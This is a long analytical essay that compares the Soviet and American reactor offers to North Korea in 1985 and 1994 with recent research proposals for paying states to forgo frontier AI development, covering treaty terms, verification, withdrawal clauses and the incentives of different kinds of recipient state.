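# Lessons of the North Korean reactor bargains for paying states to forgo frontier AI

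## What North Korea was promised in 1985 and 1994

North Korea has twice accepted limits on its nuclear programme while a foreign government was offering it nuclear power reactors. It joined the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) on 12 December 1985, and about two weeks later the Soviet Union signed an agreement to build it a nuclear power station. In the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea agreed to freeze and later dismantle the plants that could give it plutonium for bombs, and the United States agreed to arrange two reactors and fuel oil and to improve relations. Nobody completed a reactor under either arrangement. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003 and tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006.

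The Soviet offer of 1985 and the American offer of 1994 were both inducements, benefits that one state (the payer) offers another (the recipient) on condition that it limits or gives up some activity. Similar offers are now being discussed for artificial intelligence. A state might receive computing power, access to models, energy or money if it agrees not to develop frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Whether the Korean case holds lessons for such offers depends first on what the Soviet Union and the United States promised, in what order, and in return for what. The usual short account is slightly wrong on some of these points.

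### The treaty, the inspections and the two kinds of reactor

Under the 1968 NPT, states without nuclear weapons agree to forgo them in exchange for continued access to civilian nuclear technology. So that others can check this promise, each of these states must conclude an agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and open its nuclear material to accounting and inspection, known as safeguards. Article III of the treaty, which the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) quotes, extends safeguards to all nuclear material in peaceful use anywhere on a member's territory, so a country cannot join and submit only one imported reactor for inspection.

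Two other provisions of the treaty later mattered in the Korean case. *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* (Fischer 1997), an excerpt from Fischer's history of the agency, explains that a new member has 18 months to bring its safeguards agreement into force. (DPRK stands for the Democratic People's Republic of Korea, North Korea's official name.) Article X lets a member leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. According to the International Peace Institute's *North Korea and the NPT*, published shortly before the treaty's 2010 review conference, North Korea was then the only member that had ever declared its withdrawal.

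The choice of reactor matters because some reactors suit a bomb programme much better than others. A reactor runs by splitting uranium-235, which makes up less than one per cent of natural uranium. Neutrons split it most readily when a material called a moderator slows them down, and the choice of moderator largely determines what fuel the reactor needs. Graphite absorbs few neutrons, so a graphite-moderated reactor can run on natural uranium. Ordinary water, known as "light" water, absorbs more, so a light-water reactor needs enriched uranium, which has a higher share of uranium-235.

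In both kinds of reactor, some neutrons hit the far more common uranium-238 and turn it into plutonium. Bomb designers want plutonium that is almost all plutonium-239, but heavier isotopes build up the longer the fuel stays in the reactor. The operator of a simple graphite reactor can take the fuel out early. A light-water power reactor normally keeps its fuel for years, and changing it requires shutting down the reactor and opening the pressure vessel, which an inspector is unlikely to miss.

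*North Korea's Efforts to Acquire Nuclear Technology and Nuclear Weapons*, a 2006 study by Szalontai and Radchenko based on Russian and Hungarian archives, points out that plutonium from light-water reactors can also be used in an explosive, though with more difficulty. It also notes that Soviet-built light-water reactors in Eastern Europe depended on Soviet fuel, whereas North Korea could fuel a graphite reactor with uranium it mined itself. North Korea could not enrich uranium at the time, so it could not fuel a light-water reactor on its own.

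The graphite reactors were built or under construction mainly at Yongbyon, a closed research complex about 90 kilometres from Pyongyang. The complex began with Soviet help. Under a 1959 agreement, the Soviet Union supplied a small research reactor, which arrived in 1965. In 1977 North Korea put that reactor and a still smaller experimental assembly under IAEA inspection, in an agreement that covered only those two installations. From 1979, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002), North Korea built on its own a graphite reactor with an electrical output of 5 megawatts (MWe), an ore-processing plant, a plant for making fuel rods and, from about 1987, a large "Radiochemical Laboratory". The laboratory was in fact a reprocessing plant, which dissolves spent fuel and chemically separates the plutonium. Two larger graphite reactors followed, one of 50 MWe at Yongbyon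 and one of 200 MWe at Taechon.

Fischer compares the three reactors to the ones Britain used in the 1950s to make plutonium for its first warheads. The 50 MWe unit alone, due for completion in 1995, could have yielded 40 to 50 kilograms of plutonium a year, which he estimates would be enough for five to ten warheads. The mine, fuel plant, reactor and reprocessing plant could together produce plutonium without a foreign supplier. *The Origins, Evolution, and Current Politics of the North Korean Nuclear Program* (Mansourov 1995), by a former Soviet diplomat in Pyongyang, dates the startup of the 5 MWe reactor to January 1986, within weeks of North Korea's accession to the NPT.

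### The Soviet offer

By 1967 North Korean officials were asking the Soviet Union and its allies for a nuclear power station, and they kept asking for some seventeen years. Moscow had just agreed to build such stations in Bulgaria and Hungary, and South Korea started work on its own station in 1971. After the Soviet Union turned down both Romania and North Korea in the 1960s, the two governments issued a joint communiqué in 1968 that complained almost openly of Soviet reluctance. Whenever an East European country finished a reactor, North Korean diplomats approached that country too. In a typical reply in April 1983, a Hungarian foreign ministry official noted that Hungary's plant relied on Soviet documents, mostly Soviet machinery and Soviet experts, and suggested that the North Koreans apply to Moscow.

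North Korea's conduct did not help its case. In trade talks early in 1976, a deputy premier, Kong Chin-t'ae, demanded a power station in a manner that a Hungarian report called crude and insulting. Around the same time, two North Korean diplomats claimed that their country already had nuclear-tipped missiles. Szalontai and Radchenko read this as part of a campaign to create a war scare and draw the great powers into talks on Korea. This behaviour confirmed Moscow's suspicion that Kim Il Sung, the North Korean leader, wanted a bomb. By 1981 the North Koreans had become courteous, but the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia and East Germany still refused.

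Szalontai and Radchenko conclude that when Moscow decided which allies would get reactors, it cared at least as much about whether a country was technically advanced enough, loyal and controllable as about whether it had signed the NPT. In 1976 the Soviet Union agreed to build two 440-megawatt reactors in Cuba, which refused to sign the treaty. Vietnam signed in 1982, asked for a power station in 1983 and got nothing. North Korea had rejected the treaty, but it had also kept itself out of Soviet control since about 1960 and was proud of it.

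The Soviet position changed in 1984. Faced with diplomatic isolation and American pressure, Soviet leaders wanted to reconcile with Pyongyang and were willing to grant requests they had long considered awkward. They began to supply late-model jet aircraft, although they had refused to provide MiG-25 fighters three years before. Szalontai and Radchenko suggest that, because North Korea was becoming able to build nuclear plants unaided, Soviet leaders may also have thought that involvement would give them more leverage than another refusal.

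A dispatch of 9 March 1985 from the Embassy of Hungary in North Korea (1985) reports that a delegation from Gosplan, the Soviet state planning office, had visited Pyongyang from 4 to 12 February to discuss a nuclear power station. Building on an earlier agreement, which the Hungarian ambassador did not describe, the two sides had practically settled how the station would be planned, built, operated and paid for. The Soviet Union was to lend 2 billion dollars and North Korea was to contribute the same amount, but the Koreans insisted on 2 per cent interest while the Soviets proposed 4 to 6. Soviet experts would build the reactors and direct their operation for the first five years, and the Soviet Union would supply the enriched uranium for a time. North Korea accepted IAEA standards and inspections for the plant. The Koreans wanted the station finished in five years, but the Soviet experts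 thought it would take ten to twelve. Premier Kang Song-san told the delegation that the project was politically as well as economically important, because South Korea already had a nuclear power station in operation and the North wanted to offset that.

All this happened ten months before North Korea joined the NPT. Szalontai, who wrote the relevant part of the 2006 study, concluded from the Hungarian evidence that a North Korean signature was not a precondition for the change in the Soviet attitude. The usual account is that Moscow made joining the treaty a condition for supplying the reactors, and North Korea met it. Fischer describes this condition as widely reported, and Mansourov states it outright. So does Radchenko (2015), in *Russia's Policy in the Run-Up to the First North Korean Nuclear Crisis*, although he co-authored the 2006 study.

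The two accounts can be reconciled, because the Soviet Union could have decided to help for its own reasons and still have declined to sign a final agreement until North Korea joined the NPT. Szalontai and Radchenko say that Moscow pressed for accession. It would have met sharp criticism for giving advanced nuclear technology to a state that stayed outside the treaty and talked of wanting the bomb. It also could not control Kim Il Sung, so it preferred to have him bound by as many international agreements as possible. The dates fit this reading. The preliminary terms came in February, North Korea acceded on 12 December, and the formal agreement followed on 25 or 26 December, depending on the source. So the reactors probably did help persuade North Korea to sign the treaty, but the Soviet Union had offered them to repair the alliance and made accession a condition.

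The archival case is not conclusive, because it rests on what a first secretary at the Soviet embassy told a Hungarian colleague, and the terms of the earlier agreement behind the February talks remain unknown. If that agreement already mentioned the NPT, the usual account would be mostly right. Either way, the treaty went further than the February terms. North Korea had by then accepted inspection of the Soviet power station, but NPT membership obliged it to accept inspection of all its nuclear facilities, including the reactor it was about to start at Yongbyon.

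Sources also disagree about what the Soviet Union agreed to build. Radchenko writes of four reactors of the type used at Chernobyl, which would mean the RBMK, a graphite-moderated design. Mansourov, citing a trade newsletter of 2 January 1986, describes a framework agreement between the two premiers for four VVER-440s, the standard Soviet light-water reactor of that size. *Korean Peninsula Nuclear Issue* (2022), a more recent survey, also describes a light-water plant. According to the Hungarian dispatch, which does not name the type, Soviet planners could draw on a plant of similar capacity in Cuba. The Cuban reactors were 440-megawatt units, less than half the size of those at Chernobyl, which suggests a light-water design. The enriched fuel also suggests this, but only weakly, because the RBMK used slightly enriched uranium too.

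The light-water version is much better supported, by a report from the week after the signing, the Cuban comparison, and the Soviet practice of supplying VVERs to allies. Elsewhere in this literature, the 2006 study mistakenly calls North Korea's own reactor at Yongbyon an RBMK, when it was a gas-cooled reactor of the early British type. The reactor type matters because a payer that supplied graphite reactors in return for a promise not to build bombs would have been providing a good source of bomb material. The available evidence suggests that the Soviet Union did not make that mistake.

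The number of reactors is less certain. The International Peace Institute mentions two, while Mansourov lists the four in the 1985 agreement and three larger ones planned for a site at Sinpo. The design seems to have changed during planning, and the project never got much further than that stage. According to the minutes of a joint commission in April and May 1988, the Korean side pressed for the first unit to be producing by 1993, and the Soviet side replied that the choice of site was still not settled and blamed the Koreans. Moscow's recognition of South Korea in 1990 gravely damaged its relations with the North, and by the end of 1991 the Soviet Union had dissolved.

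### From accession to crisis

North Korea had joined the treaty, but it did not let inspectors in. Its safeguards agreement should have been in force by June 1987. Radchenko reports a second 18-month period, which also ran out. The agreement took effect on 10 April 1992, nearly five years late. Meanwhile, North Korea built the reprocessing plant at Yongbyon and ran the 5 MWe reactor without inspection.

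North Korean officials gave a political reason for the delay. The United States kept nuclear weapons at its bases in South Korea, about a hundred bombs and artillery shells by Mansourov's figures, and North Korea wanted those bases inspected as well. Radchenko calls the demand not unreasonable, but it had no legal basis, since a member must accept safeguards regardless of what other states do. Both Washington and Moscow told North Korea so. In September 1991 a Russian deputy foreign minister, Georgii Kunadze, warned the North Korean ambassador that further delay would end Russian involvement in the power station and in military cooperation. The ambassador answered that the matter was between his country and the IAEA. Late that year President George H. W. Bush ordered the nuclear weapons out of South Korea, and in January 1992 North Korea signed the agreement.

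Problems emerged soon after the agreement took effect. On 4 May 1992 North Korea gave the IAEA an inventory of its nuclear material, which was the agency's first official notice of the graphite reactors and the reprocessing plant. North Korean officials showed inspectors less than 100 grams of plutonium and said it came from a single round of reprocessing damaged fuel rods in 1990, but the agency's analysis of samples indicated several rounds. The plutonium did not match the waste, and neither matched what North Korea had declared about the fuel. There was therefore more plutonium somewhere, but the inspectors could not tell whether it was grams or kilograms.

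Two buildings at Yongbyon looked likely to hold the missing waste. American satellite pictures showed that they had been camouflaged with planted trees and other cover. North Korea called the buildings military sites and refused access. In February 1993 the IAEA's director general, Hans Blix, invoked the agency's right to a special inspection, which it had never before tried to use at an undeclared site. North Korea refused that too. On 10 March it objected to the resumption of Team Spirit, a joint American and South Korean military exercise. On 12 March it gave notice of withdrawal from the NPT, citing American nuclear threats and bias among the IAEA's staff.

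The withdrawal notice needed three months to take effect. On 11 June 1993, with one day left, North Korea suspended it after talks with the United States, which pledged not to use or threaten nuclear weapons against it. North Korea stayed in the treaty but now claimed a special status under which it let inspectors do little more than maintain seals and cameras. By December 1993 Blix was telling his governing board that inspection on these terms no longer gave any meaningful assurance.

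The most serious phase of the dispute began in May 1994, when the 5 MWe reactor was due to be unloaded. The arrangement of the used fuel in the core would have shown how long it had been there, and so whether North Korea had removed and reprocessed an earlier load. The IAEA asked North Korea to unload the fuel in a way that would preserve this record. North Korea removed it hastily and in such disorder that nobody could reconstruct the core's history. The agency suspended technical assistance on 10 June. Three days later North Korea left the IAEA, and on 16 June the United States proposed that the UN Security Council impose sanctions in stages. North Korea repeated that sanctions would mean war. The United States seriously considered military action, according to the International Peace Institute.

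Former President Jimmy Carter then went to Pyongyang and met Kim Il Sung. He returned with the outline of a bargain in which North Korea might stop reprocessing, not refuel the reactor and let the inspectors stay if the United States offered recognition, a promise not to attack and access to American reactor technology. Kim died before the negotiators could discuss it. Talks resumed in Geneva in August under his son, Kim Jong Il, and the two delegations signed an agreement on 21 October 1994.

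### The terms of the Agreed Framework

Later summaries of the four-page agreement tend to overstate the American commitment. In the version that the IAEA circulated to its members, *Agreed Framework of 21 October 1994* (1994), the United States undertakes to "make arrangements for the provision" of a light-water project of about 2,000 MWe, in practice two reactors of 1,000 MWe each, "by a target date of 2003". It would organise and lead an international consortium to finance and supply them. The United States, South Korea and Japan founded the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO) for this purpose in March 1995. KEDO says on its website that the United States agreed to "finance and construct" the reactors, which is a stronger commitment than the two delegations signed. The United States was also due to pay only part of the expected cost, which Fischer puts at 4 billion dollars.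 South Korea was to bear more than half, with Japan and the United States covering most of the remainder.

Clinton (1994) backed the text with a personal commitment in *US President Bill Clinton's Letter of Assurances*. He promised Kim Jong Il that he would use "the full powers of my office" to get the reactors financed and built. If the project failed for reasons beyond North Korea's control, he would use the same powers to provide reactors from the United States itself, "subject to the approval of the U.S. Congress". An identical clause covered the supply of fuel in the meantime.

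That fuel was heavy oil for heating and power stations, to replace the electricity that the frozen reactors would have produced. Deliveries were to start within three months, rise to 500,000 tonnes a year and continue until the first light-water reactor was ready. *US-DPRK Agreed Framework*, a summary by the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, gives a first instalment of 150,000 tonnes by October 1995.

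In exchange, North Korea agreed to a freeze under IAEA monitoring: within one month it would stop the 5 MWe reactor, the reprocessing plant and the fuel plant, and halt construction of the two larger reactors. It would eventually dismantle all of these, finishing when the light-water project was complete. It would safely store the spent fuel it had unloaded in May 1994 and later dispose of it without reprocessing it in North Korea. The country would also remain in the NPT. After a significant part of the light-water project was complete, but before the key nuclear components arrived, it would have to comply fully with its safeguards agreement. That included doing whatever the IAEA needed to settle the old question of the missing plutonium.

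The rest of the document dealt with relations between the United States and North Korea, which were still formally at war. Both would reduce barriers to trade and investment within three months, open liaison offices in each other's capitals and, as other issues were resolved, exchange ambassadors. The United States would give formal assurances against the threat or use of nuclear weapons. North Korea would take steps to carry out an earlier declaration with South Korea on keeping the peninsula free of nuclear weapons, and resume talks with the South.

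The text does not mention uranium enrichment by name. This omission became important in October 2002, when American officials announced that North Korea had acknowledged a secret enrichment programme.

### What had been delivered by 2006

For eight years large parts of the bargain worked. The IAEA kept inspectors at Yongbyon continuously, and North Korea produced no plutonium there. The first oil arrived in January 1995. An American contractor began packing the 8,000 spent fuel rods into steel canisters in April 1996 and finished in April 2000, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance*. But the reactors fell far behind schedule. KEDO didn't pour the concrete for the first one until August 2002, and by then it was unlikely to run before 2008.

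After the enrichment announcement, KEDO's board stopped the oil shipments starting in December 2002. North Korea lifted the freeze and ordered the inspectors out. On 10 January 2003 it announced it was leaving the NPT the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993. KEDO suspended construction in December 2003 and ended the project on 31 May 2006.

| Party | Promise | Position by 2006 |
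|---|---|---|
| **1985** | | |
| Soviet Union | A nuclear power station, probably four light-water reactors, with a loan of about $2 billion under discussion | No reactor; choice of site still open in May 1988 |
| North Korea | NPT membership, and with it safeguards on all nuclear material | Accession in December 1985; safeguards agreement in force only in April 1992; inventory never verified; withdrawal announced in January 2003 |
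| **1994** | | |
| United States | Arrangements for two 1,000 MWe light-water reactors by a target date of 2003 | Foundations of the first under way in 2002; work suspended in December 2003; project ended in May 2006 |
| United States | Heavy fuel oil, rising to 500,000 tonnes a year | Deliveries from January 1995, with delays; none from December 2002 |
| United States | Formal assurances against nuclear threat or use | Joint statement in October 2000 disclaiming hostile intent; North Korea considered the promise broken by 2002 |
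| Both | Freer trade, liaison offices, eventually ambassadors | Some American sanctions eased in 1995 and 2000; no ambassadors |
| North Korea | Monitored freeze of five plutonium-related facilities | In place from November 1994 to December 2002 |
| North Korea | Dismantling of those facilities | None |
| North Korea | Safe storage of the spent fuel, without reprocessing | Packing complete in April 2000; fuel still in the country, and American officials suspected reprocessing from 2003 |
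| North Korea | Full safeguards compliance before key reactor components arrived | Not reached; no components arrived |

The journalist Sokolin writes in *Comprehensive But Not Limitless* that North Korea's arsenal now includes some 100 warheads, but he doesn't explain how he arrived at this round figure.

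## Proposals to pay states for AI restraint

An AI equivalent of the Korean bargains would give a state some benefit in return for not training, hosting or acquiring certain frontier systems. Training occupies thousands of specialised chips, often for months. Hosting means letting a foreign company or government train or run a model in data centres on the state's territory. Acquiring a model means buying, copying or stealing its weights, the numbers that are set during training and determine how the model behaves. A state could give up one of these activities and keep the others, much as North Korea froze its plutonium plants in 1994 under a text that did not mention enrichment by name.

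So far only researchers have drafted agreements of this kind. Their drafts borrow freely from the NPT and the IAEA, but most cover the limits on AI in much more detail than the payment.

### How a payment differs from aid, sales, bans and threats

Governments already give away AI resources for reasons other than restraint. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) mentions a United States pledge of $100 million to build skills and widen access to AI in developing countries. The paper uses "benefit sharing" for any effort to spread AI's gains internationally, whether or not the giver asks for something in return. Unconditional aid may earn goodwill, but a recipient that later trained a frontier model would not be breaking a promise.

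In a chip sale the buyer pays, though the seller's government can attach conditions. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended that Washington use chips as leverage in deals with "geopolitical swing states". CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, wanted Washington to keep building data centres with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, under safeguards that would stop either from overtaking the United States in compute. Whether such a sale is also a bargain over restraint depends on how much its conditions cover. Unlike the NPT, a data-centre deal that covers only the imported chips is narrow, like the Soviet terms of February 1985, which covered a single power station.

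Export controls withhold chips and offer nothing in return. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that the controls of that time gave China no way to regain access by changing its conduct. Export controls would also work as an offer if the target country knew what it could do to have them lifted.

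An inducement leaves a state better off if it agrees, while a threat leaves it worse off if it refuses. The same rule can be an inducement for one country and a threat to another, depending on what each would have had otherwise. If the chip-producing countries agreed to sell only to states that regulate frontier AI, a country already barred from buying chips would gain a way to get them. The United Arab Emirates, which imports many advanced chips, would risk losing its access, and Belfield expects that it and Saudi Arabia might resent the arrangement.

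### Rewards for regulating frontier AI

The best-known early proposal is *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe 2024), named after "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 speech on sharing civilian nuclear technology. The United States and its democratic allies, which together contribute more than 90 per cent of the value of the AI chip supply chain, would lead a group open to most states. Members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits, and cooperate to keep high-risk systems away from non-members. The shared benefits are the payment, and O'Keefe describes them as compensation for the costs of regulation and non-proliferation.

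The states that gain most from frontier AI by default would pay. Recipients, especially poorer members, could choose among subsidised access to models, help adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity to run them, training for their specialists, and cash. O'Keefe wants these countries to help design the package from the start, partly because many feel that earlier schemes such as the IAEA's fell short, and partly because China may offer technology with fewer conditions.

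Members give up rather little in exchange. They may develop frontier AI that meets common safety standards, and the agreement does not cover models without dangerous capabilities. Inspectors from a central organisation and reviewers from other members would check compliance. A state that broke the rules would risk being expelled and losing frontier hardware and software. However, O'Keefe worries that a state might leave and keep the chips and model weights it had received.

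Belfield's "Secure Chips Agreement" would reward compliant states with access to advanced AI chips, which they would buy at their own expense. An International AI Agency would set and monitor safeguards, and members would export large quantities of the most advanced chips only to states that the agency found compliant. Exports would stop if a state stopped complying and could resume once it complied again. Belfield thinks this would work because new chips make old ones obsolete within years or even months, so a state cannot stockpile enough to stay competitive. The chips are closer to the heavy fuel oil in the North Korean bargains than to the reactors, because they arrive in instalments that the supplier can interrupt.

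Belfield also proposes a partnership in which the United States, its allies and private companies train frontier models together, most likely at sites in the United States. Allied countries would share the costs and get access to the models, though Washington would probably make the final decisions. If the partnership went well, other national and private projects could merge into it, and chipmakers might eventually sell their best chips only to it. An ally would then have given up its own frontier programme in return for access to a shared one. Belfield presents the partnership mainly as a way to pool resources, but it would require more restraint than the chip agreement.

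*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a "conditional AI safety treaty" whose terms do not include payment. Above a certain amount of training compute, government AI safety institutes would examine a model during its development, and if they found the risk unacceptable, the state responsible would have to pause the work. Scholefield, Martin and Barten discuss inducements separately. They consider a joint research institute, the sharing of AI resources, and trade, and judge the last two most promising. The trade idea comes from earlier work by Trager and colleagues, in which states certified as meeting international standards would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states.

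The recommended provisions set no penalty for a government that refuses to order a pause. A government is most likely to refuse when the model is valuable, but the treaty itself would give it nothing for stopping. Trade privileges might help, but they would still have to be added to the treaty.

### Rewards for staying out of the race

Dennis and colleagues come closer to the idea of paying a state to abstain. They sort what could be shared into the inputs of AI development (compute, skilled people, data and training methods), access to finished systems, and a portion of the money that AI earns. Any of these could depend on joining a safety agreement. They add that the leading AI states could promise other states money and useful technologies to keep them from pursuing risky AI development. If the promise is credible, the recipient may do better by cutting its AI investment and taking the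 benefits than by entering an expensive race it will probably lose.

Dennis and colleagues make this argument in words, but a simple inequality makes it easier to see what it depends on. Let *V* be the value of winning the race rather than losing it, *p* the state's chance of winning, and *C* the cost of competing. Let *B* be the promised benefit and *q* the chance that the payer delivers. A state that considers only these quantities should accept the offer when

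*qB* > *pV* − *C*.

If the recipient's trust in the payer, *q*, falls by half, the payer has to promise twice as much. That trust may be low. Dennis and colleagues expect potential recipients to be sceptical of large promises about AI because most rich countries have fallen short on aid. The United Nations target is for rich countries to give 0.7 per cent of their national income, and in 2023 only five of 31 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, exceeded it.

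The form of the benefit also matters. Dennis and colleagues cite models of AI competition by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe in which a leading state that shares technology narrows the gap and may lead the state behind it to join a race it would otherwise have avoided. Sharing technology thus raises *p* as well as *B* in the inequality. Money can have a similar effect if the recipient spends it on chips, although paying in stages may make that easier to prevent.

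Dennis and colleagues list possible benefits and motives for a bargain, but do not settle which systems a recipient would forgo or what would happen if it cheated. Some of the benefits do come with a way to penalize cheating, because a provider of cloud computing can adjust or withdraw access.

### A halt led by the United States and China

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes the most drastic restraint. Under its draft treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop progress towards AI far beyond human ability, perhaps for decades. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that regards such systems as a likely cause of human extinction.

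The draft bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and requires approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that predates the draft, took about 4 × 10²⁴, so the ban would cover new training runs smaller than some that companies had already completed. The draft also restricts research into better training methods and requires any cluster equivalent to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips to be kept in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about 500,000 dollars in 2025. People could keep using existing AI.

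Scher and colleagues discuss payment in one sentence of their main argument. They write that states other than the two leading ones might join in return for "benefits such as security and access to AI infrastructure for allowed use", with economic sanctions where that is not enough. Non-members could not own or operate the restricted chips. The two leading states would receive no payment. Each would stop because the other did, which makes their part of the deal an arms-control agreement.

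The penalties are much more detailed than the benefits. An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, could demand extra monitoring or the surrender of hardware, call for sanctions, and recommend "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on AI facilities. The council acts by consensus, so either country could presumably block a finding against itself. The draft also allows a member with credible evidence to take protective action on its own, so a dispute between the two countries could bypass the council.

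This draft departs most usefully from the nuclear precedent in its withdrawal clause. The clause borrows the wording of Article X of the NPT but requires twelve months' notice instead of three. The departing state must also hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment before leaving. When North Korea left the NPT, it kept its plants and spent fuel. A stricter clause would have put it more clearly in the wrong but would not by itself have removed the fuel. A state determined to keep its chips could also ignore the AI clause.

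| Proposal | Payer | Recipient | Benefit | What the recipient forgoes | On breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Keefe | States that gain most from frontier AI | Other members, especially poorer ones | Model access, computing capacity, training, cash | Frontier development below common safety standards; helping non-members obtain high-risk systems | Expulsion and loss of frontier hardware and software |
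| Belfield, chip agreement | None; the recipient buys the chips | States with approved safeguards | Permission to import the most advanced chips | Frontier training outside those safeguards | Exports stop until it complies |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Not specified | Not specified | None in the terms; resource sharing and trade suggested | Models that auditors judge unacceptably risky | No penalty specified |
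| Dennis and colleagues | Leading AI states or companies | States behind the frontier, possibly rivals | AI resources, model access or money | Risky development, or freedom from safety rules | Not specified; the payer can withdraw some benefits |
| Scher and colleagues | Coalition led by the United States and China | Other states that join | Security, and AI infrastructure for permitted uses | Training above 10²⁴ operations and related research | Monitoring, surrender of chips, sanctions, possibly force |

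### Benefit sharing and power sharing

These proposals require very different sacrifices, and the same payment will not buy all of them. *Sharing the AI Windfall* (Justen 2024) distinguishes benefit sharing, which leaves the balance of power between giver and recipient roughly unchanged, from power sharing, which changes it noticeably. Dennis and colleagues use "benefit sharing" for both.

According to Justen, a government shares benefits when it gives money, energy, medical technology, monitored access to a model, or a model one to three generations old. It shares power when it gives the weights of a frontier model, offensive military technology, or a veto over how the most advanced systems are developed and used. The distinction is not sharp, because even a payment made only in money may change the balance of power if it is very large and the giver cannot take it back.

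Justen argues that a state asked to sacrifice something significant, such as its own advanced AI programme, may insist on power in return. In his example, China agrees to stop while the United States carries on. If the United States then broke its word, it would control a decisive technology and China would have gained little from its restraint. China could not recover the loss afterwards, and Justen thinks it might even attack American data centres to prevent this outcome. A veto or a copy of the model would protect China better than a subsidy.

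But power is also what the paying state least wants to give. Dennis and colleagues expect disputes over sharing to be sharpest when AI matters most strategically. A leading state that seeks a rival's restraint to keep its lead cannot give up that lead in exchange. It could keep the model weights and offer shared control over decisions, but then it would have to accept a foreign veto over its most important technology.

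Justen does not discuss the Agreed Framework, but his distinction between benefits and power fits it well. Fuel oil, electricity and easier trade were benefits, and so were the light-water reactors, which would have added little to North Korea's ability to make bombs. In exchange, North Korea was supposed to give up power by dismantling its source of bomb material. Only the American assurance against nuclear threat or use addressed that loss directly, and Justen would count such a promise among the benefits.

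On his reasoning, the United States asked North Korea to give up power and offered mostly benefits in return. The plutonium freeze held for eight years on those terms, so the bargain was not necessarily bound to fail for that reason. However, North Korea never reached the stage at which it would have had to give up the option permanently.

### Three kinds of recipient

For a state with no realistic frontier programme, *p* in the inequality is close to zero. Belfield, relying on a projection by Sevilla and colleagues, expects the largest training run in 2030 could need five gigawatts of electricity and hundreds of billions of dollars in cumulative investment. Most governments will never attempt such a run, so paying them not to would change nothing. They can instead be paid to refuse to host foreign developers that want to escape regulation, to enforce export controls, or to support a common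 standard.

The price of that cooperation may rise. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, an equally capable model would take roughly a twenty-seventh of the computation after three years, and a country that could not have built it before might be able to. A promise that requires a poor state to give up nothing today could therefore become a real sacrifice, at least for models that are dangerous but no longer at the frontier.

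Vietnam is a better comparison than North Korea, which was never in this position during the two bargains. Vietnam got no power station from Moscow even after signing the NPT. It had already promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, and there is no sign that Moscow feared what it would do without the station.

Middle powers have enough money, energy or expertise to host or join a frontier project, but they depend on foreign chips. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia fit this description, as do France and Canada in different ways. Dennis and colleagues noted in January 2025 that companies in France, Canada and the Emirates were pursuing frontier capabilities. A payment might change what these states do. CNAS, for example, suggests that the United States help other countries obtain useful AI applications to reduce their demand for their own frontier compute.

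A middle power of this kind resembles North Korea in 1985, which wanted a nuclear plant it could not build alone. American motives for interest in Gulf data centres are also mixed, as Soviet motives were then, because the United States wants both markets for its companies and partners against China.

Unlike North Korea, which could make plutonium without a foreign supplier, a Gulf state has no domestic source of advanced chips. Belfield considers smuggling limited and thinks anyone trying to build an independent supply chain is years from having one. Chip suppliers therefore have more leverage than Moscow had, as long as they act together. O'Keefe concedes that his scheme would be much weaker if China built its own chip industry and was not part of the scheme. A middle power could then turn to another seller, which North Korea never managed to find in the 1980s.

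China is the obvious example of a rival already at the frontier. In 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. With *p* that high and *V* possibly enormous, the inequality requires a benefit larger than any government is likely to offer. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not agree to slow down on terms that leave it permanently in second place. He recommends that the United States threaten to throttle trade, rather than offer payment, to get a deal that binds both sides. Dennis and colleagues see some room for conditional sharing with competitors if the United States became dominant in AI, mainly to reassure them that their basic economic and security interests were safe.

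Like such a rival, North Korea in 1994 had a working programme and could credibly threaten to continue it. In every other respect it was far weaker than the states it negotiated with, and it accepted limits that the United States did not accept for itself. China would be very unlikely to do that. The closest AI counterpart to North Korea in 1994 would be a middle power that had obtained enough chips to start its own frontier programme and then negotiated over stopping it. No such case has occurred, but the Korean record is more relevant to one than to a settlement between Washington and Beijing.

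### Whether anyone had made such an offer by late 2026

As of early December 2026, no government appears to have publicly offered another a benefit for forgoing frontier AI. The United States and China discussed AI several times during the year, but accounts of those talks do not mention such an offer. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping signed nothing on AI safeguards when they met in Beijing in May, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026), and by September the AI chips licensed for sale had still not shipped. Shortly before the next summit, Campbell (2026) wrote in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal* that a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely, but that cooperation on its most dangerous risks might be possible.

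The three-day summit in Washington in late September led to a channel for handling AI-related incidents and a plan for talks on AI in November. The two governments also kept working on tariff cuts covering about 30 billion dollars of goods, and China agreed to buy American coal. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, reports these trade terms alongside the AI channel but does not connect them with any limit on AI development. A private offer is possible. Historians know the Soviet terms of February 1985, for example, mainly because a Hungarian diplomat reported them home.

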